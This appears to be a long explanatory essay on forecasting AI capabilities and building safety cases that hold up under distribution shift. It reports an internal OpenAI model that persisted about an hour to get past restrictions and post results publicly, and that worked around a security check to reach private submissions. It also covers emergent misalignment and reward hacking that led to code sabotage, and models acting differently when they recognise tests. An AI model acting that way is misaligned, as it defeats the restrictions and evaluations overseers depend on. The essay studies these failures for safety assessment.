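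The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a 16-fold rise in 13 months. The prediction market had put the chance of a score of 40% or more at about one in three, so the result was above the median forecast but well within the expected range. Because each project is scored all or nothing, small improvements can also raise the index sharply. If every project were a chain of 50 equally hard steps, accuracy per step would only have had to rise from about 93% to 98% to produce this increase.

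AI progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 surprised forecasters. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems, and the record was 18.8% on December 21, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. In February, Manifold traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and the estimate was still 4% in May. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

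If a developer has seen a test's problems, its models' scores can overstate their ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI, which funded the test, had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so access doesn't seem to explain the earlier progress.

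One result that traders thought 4% likely doesn't prove they forecast badly. With six independent questions like those in the table, the chance that at least one result would fall in the top 4% of the forecasts is about 22%. Still, other forecasters erred in the same direction. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and new results soon suggested that this was far too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions on January 14, 2026. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

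Success on one test also does little to predict success on another. GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect results on the Tier 4 mathematics problems, but in Anthropic's November comparison it scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. A developer who used either score to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

Forecasts of danger had a mixed record in 2025. Forecasters underestimated AI performance on Cybench by 20 points, their largest error on the five AI tests in the survey. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI found that many of them had doubted that models could help an expert develop a truly new threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters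 underestimated how soon that would happen. These are only two cases, but forecasters underestimated the danger in both.

### What OpenAI knew about Astra

OpenAI had seen its models' cybersecurity skills rise quickly before Astra. It reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) that its best score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy.

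On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber capability, "Critical", for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert judgment.

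OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it saw the test results. It quickly paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had previously focused on the work that seemed riskiest and had not covered every run with tools. Some work with Astra had therefore been done under weaker controls than OpenAI wanted after seeing the results.

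The August 18 statement also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI attributes the pause partly to Astra's results and partly to a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face that did not involve Astra. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

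OpenAI had foreseen the direction of progress, but neither August statement includes a forecast of when a model would reach Critical. The company had a test result from an existing model and a cautious rule for acting on it. It added safeguards because it could not rule out that Astra had the ability. This rule protects against ambiguous results, but not during the time between a model gaining an ability and somebody testing for it. The plan to learn from smaller runs works only if their results carry over to the largest run.

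### Safety margins and the spacing of tests

A developer can shorten that time by testing during training. Suppose the error rate per step halves each time training compute quadruples, and the threshold is 50% success on a dangerous 50-step task.

| Training compute so far | Error per step | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 0.5% |
| 4 times as much | 5% | 7.7% |
| 16 times as much | 2.5% | 28% |
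| 64 times as much | 1.25% | 53% |

A developer who tests only at the start and end sees 0.5% and then 53%, which is already over the threshold. Testing after every fourfold increase gives two warnings in between. Snell and colleagues could predict at most one fourfold increase ahead, and only in some cases, so a fourfold gap between tests is better treated as the widest reasonable one than as a safe one.

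The developer also needs an alarm level below the threshold, at which training stops until stronger safeguards are ready. It should be the lowest score from which the model could plausibly reach the threshold before the next test. In this example, the alarm should be set at about 25% success if errors can at most halve between tests, or about 6% if they might fall to a quarter. OpenAI's hacking scores show how large the margin may have to be. One test was in August 2025 and the next was in November, and an alarm at 50% would have given no warning before the score passed 75%.

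The developer should also leave a margin for measurement error. If a model succeeds at 10 of 100 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 16%, which is the figure to compare with the alarm level. The test should give the model good tools, several attempts and some fine-tuning on the task, since a determined user may do the same. The gap between 55% and 85% in the SWE-bench forecasts suggests how much such effort can matter.

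Scoring individual steps shows progress earlier than counting finished tasks. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 tasks to expect three successes, whereas 1,000 scored steps are enough to tell 90% accuracy from 95%. The tester should report the hardest steps separately, because the average would hide a step that the model can't yet do.

Tests also need to be hard enough that models don't reach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so the same test can't show how much better the next model is. A developer that has run out of harder tests can assume that the next model will cross the threshold and prepare the safeguards, as OpenAI did for the High level. This requires no forecast, but it costs money and causes delay whenever the assumption is wrong, and it covers only the level that the developer has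 prepared for. Eight months after OpenAI described that policy for the High level, it had a model that might be at the Critical level.

Developers should not rely on training compute alone to decide when to test a model again. Allowing one retry per step raised the success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 60% without any further training, so developers should also retest before giving a model new tools, more attempts or more time to work.

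## Checking whether test results still hold when conditions change

New tools and longer working time are examples of distribution shift, a difference between a model's test conditions and the conditions in which people use it. A failure rate in a safety case describes the test conditions, so it applies to later use only as far as the two match, and often they don't match well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* calls this problem the evaluation gap.

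In the failure-rate sum, a shift in conditions can change *P*(*x*), the mix of prompts, because different people use the model or the same people ask for different things. It can also change *p*(*x*), the chance that a given prompt leads to a failure, because the model has different tools, instructions or training. Assessors can sometimes correct for a changed mix by reweighting the existing results, but a changed *p*(*x*) requires new tests.

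### New users and topics

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's conversations are in English, with 1 failure per 100,000, and 5% are in Swahili, with 20 failures per 100,000. The overall rate is 1.95 per 100,000. If the company expands in East Africa and the Swahili share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 8.6, more than four times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. An assessor who has a failure rate for each group can calculate this without running new tests, as long as the conversations within each group stay similar. Differences between languages are a realistic worry. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the finding that performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts.

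Reweighting can't help with a group that the test left out. If one conversation in 1,000 is of an untested kind, and the assessor knows nothing else about that kind, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000, even if the test included thirty million conversations of other kinds without a failure. Such gaps are common. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists image inputs and conversations in languages other than English among the things its alignment tests did not cover.

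An assessor can check whether test prompts differ from recent real ones by training a small classifier to tell them apart. An AUROC near 50% means the classifier can't distinguish them. This check detects large shifts but misses small ones. If 1% of real prompts are of an entirely new kind and the rest match the test, even the best possible classifier would score only 50.5%.

### New tools

Giving a model tools can make new failures possible even when the prompt stays the same, because the model can act on a bad answer. A chatbot asked to free up disk space can only give advice, but an agent with access to the files might delete the wrong folder.

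Testers can measure how the model uses the tool in a sealed-off copy of the real system, or with another model simulating the tool's results, as Williams and colleagues did for coding tasks. They can also limit how severe failures are without knowing how often they occur. If a refund tool can't pay out more than $50 a day in total, wrong refunds cost at most $50 a day, no matter what the model does or who persuades it to issue them.

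It is harder to find out what people will ask for once they learn that the tool exists. Tools can also interact, and ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A model that is safe with either email or file storage alone may still email somebody a private file when it has both. Limiting the harm each tool can do on its own doesn't always limit the harm a combination can do.

### Narrow training with wide effects

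Developers often retrain a model for one purpose and retest it only for that purpose, which can miss harmful changes in its other behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The bad behavior on other subjects disappeared when the examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

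The selected questions were open-ended and brought the behavior out, so the 20% rate does not estimate how often it would appear in ordinary use. Few developers would knowingly train on such data, but the experiment shows that testing only a model's coding can miss the most serious effect of training it on code. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it then behaved badly on other subjects only when the trigger was present.

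A later study found misbehavior that depended on context, though nobody had deliberately trained the model to behave that way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks whose scoring allowed cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehavior persisted when it worked as an agent. A safety case based on the chat tests would have been wrong about how the model behaved as an agent.

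After any retraining, an assessor can rerun all the tests, including those on subjects unrelated to the retraining, in each setting where they expect people to use the model. These reruns don't cover settings that nobody thought to include.

### Longer tasks

A model that works for days has more chances to fail than one that answers a question. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has a one in 1,000 chance of working. A model that stops after ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. Greater persistence can therefore make this kind of failure more likely even if the model's skill and goals stay the same.

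OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. They occurred during limited, monitored staff use of an internal model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods, the same model that disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. In one case, a user told the model to post its results only internally, but it followed the task's written rules, which asked for public posting, and published them on a public website. Restrictions should have kept it from reaching the site, but it kept trying for about an hour until it got past them, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the results and built on them.

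In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and deliberately worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome would not be. A test that scores actions one at a time, as many tests for shorter tasks do, can therefore pass every step and miss the unacceptable outcome.

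OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behavior in use. It had noticed that models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the task until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

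The account shows that limited release can reveal failures that tests miss, but it is weak evidence about how often the improved model fails. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were run before or after the pause, so nobody can use the weeks without observed failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehavior. The new evaluations could miss a new kind of failure on a still longer task, just as the old ones missed these.

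Tests of long tasks also have to deal with how inconsistent the errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail systematically, making the same mistake each time, or erratically. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is measured here as variance divided by total error, so 0 means all errors are systematic and 1 means all are erratic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose in every case as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones.

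Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 10 to 4 but incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. The main consequence for an assessor is that one run of a long task is weak evidence about the next. Repeating each task many times gives a better estimate of how often the model fails, although new kinds of failure may keep appearing.

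Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their method only works when the right answer is known, so it can't measure hidden or open-ended goals. OpenAI's incidents also don't fit the description of an accident well, because the model's unwanted actions served its task and it kept trying them after being blocked. A safety case for long tasks has to allow for both kinds of failure.

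### Recognizing a test

Even a test with the right users, tools and task length can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how overseers or graders will judge it.

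| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations in a simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

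Smaller open models are much worse at telling tests from real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 71.4%, against 81.9% for people. The best model reached only 62.2% on prompts that separated format from purpose, where some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Much of these models' apparent awareness is sensitivity to format, which testers can change.

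Building tests from real material seems to make them harder to tell from real use, though the result depends on the measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares several kinds of test with real coding sessions. Probes on the model's activations couldn't distinguish tests built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. When asked directly, the model could partly tell these apart, but it couldn't tell real sessions from invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Fully invented scenarios were the easiest to tell from real use on both measures. Anthropic also points out that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcripts to build tests from.

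A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models studied, with an AUROC above 70% at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

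### Acting differently because of it

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, recognizing the test does not distort the results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore separates a model's ability to recognize tests from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the conclusion. It measures only the ability, because methods for measuring the tendency are still at an early stage.

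This tendency can make a safety case seriously understate how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 conversations it classifies as real use, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it identified tests as well as GPT-5.2's detector, it would classify at most 1.1% of traditional test conversations as real use, and testers would find at most one failure per 90,000 conversations. It would fail about 86 times as often in real use. If it identified every test, testers would never see a failure, and the 3/*n* bound would keep shrinking as they ran more tests, even though the real failure rate stayed the same. Replaying real conversations would reveal roughly nine-tenths of the true rate, since the detector labeled at most about 14% of them as tests.

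To find out whether real models behave like this, researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behavior changes. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 100 invented situations designed to elicit unethical actions, such as deleting evidence. The model's output described the situation as a likely test in more than 80% of cases, and the model took no misaligned action in any of the 100. The researchers then found directions in its activations associated with tests or fake content, and weakened them while the model worked. The rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8–9%, depending on the direction. Ten random changes of the same size produced no misaligned actions.

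By the 3/*n* rule, the clean result gave an upper bound of 3%. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of several directions, so chance may have raised it somewhat, but it suggests that awareness had hidden part of the risk. The effect varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in situations about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting situations without interference, so Anthropic concluded that much of the improvement was real.

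Weakening a direction can also damage the model's good behavior directly. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out, and a later experiment on another model shows that the concern is serious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 units inside QwQ-32B most strongly tied to statements about being tested. Holding these units at their usual level almost eliminated the statements, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. When the researchers preserved the part of the units' output that pushes the model towards refusing, about half of the lost refusals came back and the statements stayed rare. So about half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusals came from interfering with refusal itself. The disappearance of the statements explained only 4–10% of the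 drop in refusals.

Test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 away from test awareness roughly doubled its compliance with harmful requests, from 20% to 42%, but the same treatment lowered QwQ's from 36% to 29%. A model may see less reason to refuse if it believes the situation isn't real. Its behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026), Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the test as one of ability than when it treated it as one of safety. Inserting such a thought into its reasoning usually shifted its behavior in the same direction.

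Telling a model whether a situation is real isn't enough to establish whether it behaves well only when tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. With no introduction, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If the models were behaving well only for the grader, the second message should not have had a similar effect.

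*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness did not increase the measured bias in either of the two models where the researchers could try it. They couldn't apply the method to Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned tests most often and showed little bias, so it remains unclear whether that model's low bias depends on recognizing tests.

Removing a model's remarks about tests from its reasoning does not ensure that it will behave the same way in tests and in real use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference in behavior was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

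Evaluators have sometimes limited their claims because models can recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rate of deception, according to Fortune (2025). In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it chose not to report full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model clearly recognized them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model for the same reason.

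An assessor can compare how often a model recognizes tests and real conversations, and report how its behavior changes when researchers suppress that recognition. Nobody can yet convert these measurements into a correction factor for the failure rate. Even a realistic test may also fail to elicit some behavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. UK AISI points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and the test might never give it such an opportunity.

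### Deciding when a claim expires

The billing chatbot from the second section shows how to keep a claim up to date. The company has shown that fewer than 2.5% of its conversations end in a serious failure. It now wants to serve Spanish-speaking customers, let the chatbot pay refunds, and raise the limit on a conversation from 20 turns to 100. It can proceed as follows:

1. List everything that has changed since the test, including the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions, task length, users and languages. Changes that outside suppliers made belong on the list too.
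2. Mark each change that could affect how often the chatbot fails or how bad a failure could be. If nobody can explain why a change is harmless, treat it as one that matters.
3. Retest the marked changes, first separately and then together, with conversations that resemble the new use. Check how often the model recognizes the new test as a test.
4. Restate the claim for the new conditions, with a date and the events that will end it.

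| Change | New test | The claim expires if |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking customers | 1,500 billing conversations in Spanish, with at most 27 serious failures | Customers start using another language |
| Refunds, with at most one wrong refund per 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests in a copy of the payment system, with no wrong refund | The refund limit rises or the tool gains another function |
| Up to 100 turns | Whole conversations of that length, each repeated several times | The turn limit rises again |
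| Any new model version | All of the above, and the original test | The supplier replaces or retrains the model |

Giving the claim a fixed end date guards against changes that nobody notices. To set the date, the company can check its records for how long failure rates usually stayed within the claim's margin, and choose a shorter period. It should also end the claim early if monitoring finds a new kind of serious failure, as OpenAI in effect did when it paused its long-running model.

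New information can make a claim outdated even if the model stays the same. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A more capable successor also needs a new argument. Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analyzed. The successor may also be better at recognizing the old tests as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that internal signs of this awareness grew steadily with size across 15 models, although Nayan and colleagues found that training mattered more than size.

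The company can use monitoring to detect a change in an ordinary failure rate. Suppose it checks 500 random conversations a week and the usual failure rate is 1.8%, or nine failures. An alarm set at 16 failures would go off by chance in about one week in 50. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about seven weeks out of ten, so the company would probably know within two weeks.

The same approach fails for a claim of one failure in 10 million conversations. If that rate rose a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, a weekly sample of 500 would still have a 99.5% chance of containing no failures. A claim about rare failures therefore has to expire when a listed condition changes, even if monitoring has found no failures.

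## Combining the evidence in a safety case

An up-to-date failure rate is evidence, but someone still has to argue from it that a model is safe to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is an early proposal that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, which explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For severe failures, the explanation can rest on four supports, which need different kinds of predictability.

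| Support | Predictability it needs | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to cause the harm | Typical-case if the model is far below the necessary ability, tail if it is close | Better tools, more attempts, or a model that hides what it can do |
| Measured and extrapolated failure rates are low enough | Typical-case for common failures, tail for rare ones | Risky prompts or triggers that the test missed, or changed conditions |
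| A program checks each output before it takes effect | Neither, for the errors that the program checks | Harmful outputs that count as correct |
| No failure can do much harm | Neither, if the limit covers all failures together | A way around the limit |

A modest test of a model's usual performance is enough to show that it can't write working code, and so won't write a cyberattack. For a model closer to having this ability, the argument depends on the best result a determined user could get in many attempts, which is a question about the tail. OpenAI can no longer use inability to rule out cyberattacks by its strongest models, because it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability. Any safety case for Astra has to rely on supports other than inability.

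Containment restricts what a model can access, and monitoring checks for problems while the model is working. They can prevent some failures and limit the damage from others.

### When the numbers can be multiplied

Suppose a model writes a harmful command once in 100,000 tasks, and a second model checks its commands. In a test, the second model missed 1% of harmful commands. The rate at which harm gets through is

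*P*(harm) = *P*(harmful command) × *P*(the check misses it, given that command)

Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of writing a harmful command, and a second model that checks its commands misses 1% of harmful ones. Multiplying the two figures gives a one in 10 million chance that a harmful command gets through. But the 1% was measured on commands that testers chose, and the calculation requires the miss rate for harmful commands that the first model actually writes. If the same confusing inputs mislead both models, the check might miss half of those commands, and the true rate would be one in 200,000.

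Confidence also falls as a case depends on more claims. If it needs ten upper bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. To keep that chance no higher than 5%, the developer needs 99.5% confidence in each bound. At that level, *n* tests with no failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

### Checking each answer with a proof

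Even excellent average performance gives a user little assurance that a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove to a separate program, the verifier, that each answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove in advance that it is reliable. The work appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

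One of the guarantees, called soundness, holds for every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every possible model:

*P*(the verifier accepts *y*) ≤ *s*

Here *s* is a small error probability that depends only on the verifier's design. The guarantee still holds if the model has a backdoor, has complete information about how the verifier works, or has unlimited computing power to search for outputs that the verifier would wrongly accept.

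The other guarantee holds only on average, over inputs drawn from a stated distribution:

*P*(the model gives an answer and the verifier accepts its proof) ≥ *β*

A trained model will sometimes give a wrong answer, or a right answer with a faulty proof, so nobody can expect it to succeed on every input.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a simple task, finding the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 36, a model might answer 12 and give 1 and −2 as its proof. The verifier checks that 12 divides both 84 and 36, and that 1 × 84 + (−2) × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 12. A wrong answer can't pass both checks, so *s* is zero.

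An ordinary small model got 99.8% of these problems right but proved none of its answers. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved 60.3% of its answers. When the training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, the model got 98.6% right and proved 96.0%. In 1,000 problems, the ordinary model would give about two wrong answers, indistinguishable from the correct ones. About 40 of the best self-proving model's answers would be rejected, many of them correct, but no wrong answer would be accepted.

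If users start asking harder questions, the 96% may fall, but the verifier will still reject every wrong answer. Distribution shift then makes the system less useful without making its accepted answers less reliable. Such a system is safe only where people can manage without an answer.

In theory, proofs of this kind exist for a very wide range of problems, though producing them may take an impractical amount of computing. In practice, the task needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a verifier that people can write. Arithmetic, formal mathematics and checking a program against a formal specification meet these requirements, but judging whether medical advice will harm a particular patient does not. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. A correct answer can still be harmful. For example, a verifier that checks whether a cyberattack works would accept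 one that does.

Developers now widely use a verifier's verdicts as training rewards. This can make a model more accurate on average, but the guarantee for every input requires running the verifier on each answer during deployment.

### A support agent that can delete accounts

A hypothetical photo-storage company wants an AI agent to handle 10,000 customer conversations a day. The agent can issue refunds and delete accounts. A wrong refund costs the company at most $40, but a wrong deletion can destroy a family's only copies of its photos.

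About 2,000 conversations a day concern refunds. Human staff have handled these requests for years, so the company replays 3,000 recent ones in a copy of its payment system. The agent decides 30 (1%) wrongly, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.4%. The company tolerates an error rate of 2%, so typical-case evidence is enough for this part of the case. The payment system also stops issuing refunds after 3,000 in a day, so the company can lose at most $120,000 a day if a trick for getting undeserved refunds spreads online.

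For deletions, the company tolerates one permanent, wrongful deletion per 10 million conversations, or about one every 2.7 years. It runs 300,000 conversations from its logs in a copy of the account system, and the agent wrongly deletes no accounts. That record supports a bound of only one in 100,000, which would allow a wrongful deletion every ten days. The company therefore adds a tail argument, estimating how close each test conversation came to a wrongful deletion and extrapolating with the Gumbel-tail method. The forecast is a 17% chance of at least one wrongful deletion in a year, which corresponds to about one in 20 million conversations, half the tolerated rate.

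A reviewer should ask where the 300,000 conversations came from. Customers have always deleted their accounts themselves on a settings page, so the logs contain almost no requests for deletion. Once the agent can delete accounts, people will ask it to. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 is a request to remove one person from a family plan, and the agent deletes the whole family's account in 1% of those cases. This alone would cause one wrongful deletion per 500,000 conversations, or about seven a year, which is 20 times the tolerated rate. The forecast did not account for these errors because the test contained no such requests.

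The company could write test conversations about family plans. It would need to run about 6,000 of them without a failure to show that this one problem stays within the tolerated rate, and there may be other problems that nobody has thought of.

Changing how deletion works would help more. The company could have the account system send a code to the account holder's registered phone, along with the account's name and number of photos, and refuse to delete anything without that code. The system could also keep deleted photos for 30 days and notify everyone on the plan. Ordinary software would enforce these rules, whatever the agent does.

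If one in 20 customers enters the code without noticing the mistake, the family-plan problem leads to a deletion in one of 10 million conversations, which uses up the whole allowance. If one in 50 of those families then fails to restore the photos in time, permanent losses fall to one in 500 million. The company can measure both proportions in trials with customers, because neither is very small. It has replaced a claim about a model's rare behavior with claims about fairly common human behavior. The trials should follow the same customers through both steps, since someone who misreads the first message may misread the second.

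The protection is also weaker if the agent can change a customer's registered phone number, because a thief could persuade it to redirect the code. The reviewer has to examine the agent's permissions together, even if each one looks harmless by itself.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company plans to review these documents. Another team member looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI is to start a prepared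 plan for pausing all affected training. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

A dissent report could well catch a gap like the one in the deletion case, because its author has a reason to ask what the test left out. The report's value depends on how freely people can disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts as before. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case program. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left that autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and called for the rigor of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that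 it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent or reduce the harm. This is a sensible way to combine imperfect protections, but the layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and a safety case needs evidence that they do.

When Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" in a risk report on one of its models, a reader can't tell whether that means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

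Anthropic and OpenAI are probably not typical AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

### Objections from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026 by three researchers in York, argues that safety cases for AI usually begin too late. A developer builds a model, tests it for dangerous behavior, and argues that release is safe because the tests found none. Aircraft engineers instead point to decisions throughout a plane's design that made a crash less likely, and testing is one part of that evidence.

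The York researchers also criticize a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template omits the reasoning connecting the two, such as why the tests cover the attacks that matter. The first version of the deletion case has the same defect, because nobody argued that old conversations would resemble new ones. Without this reasoning, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made.

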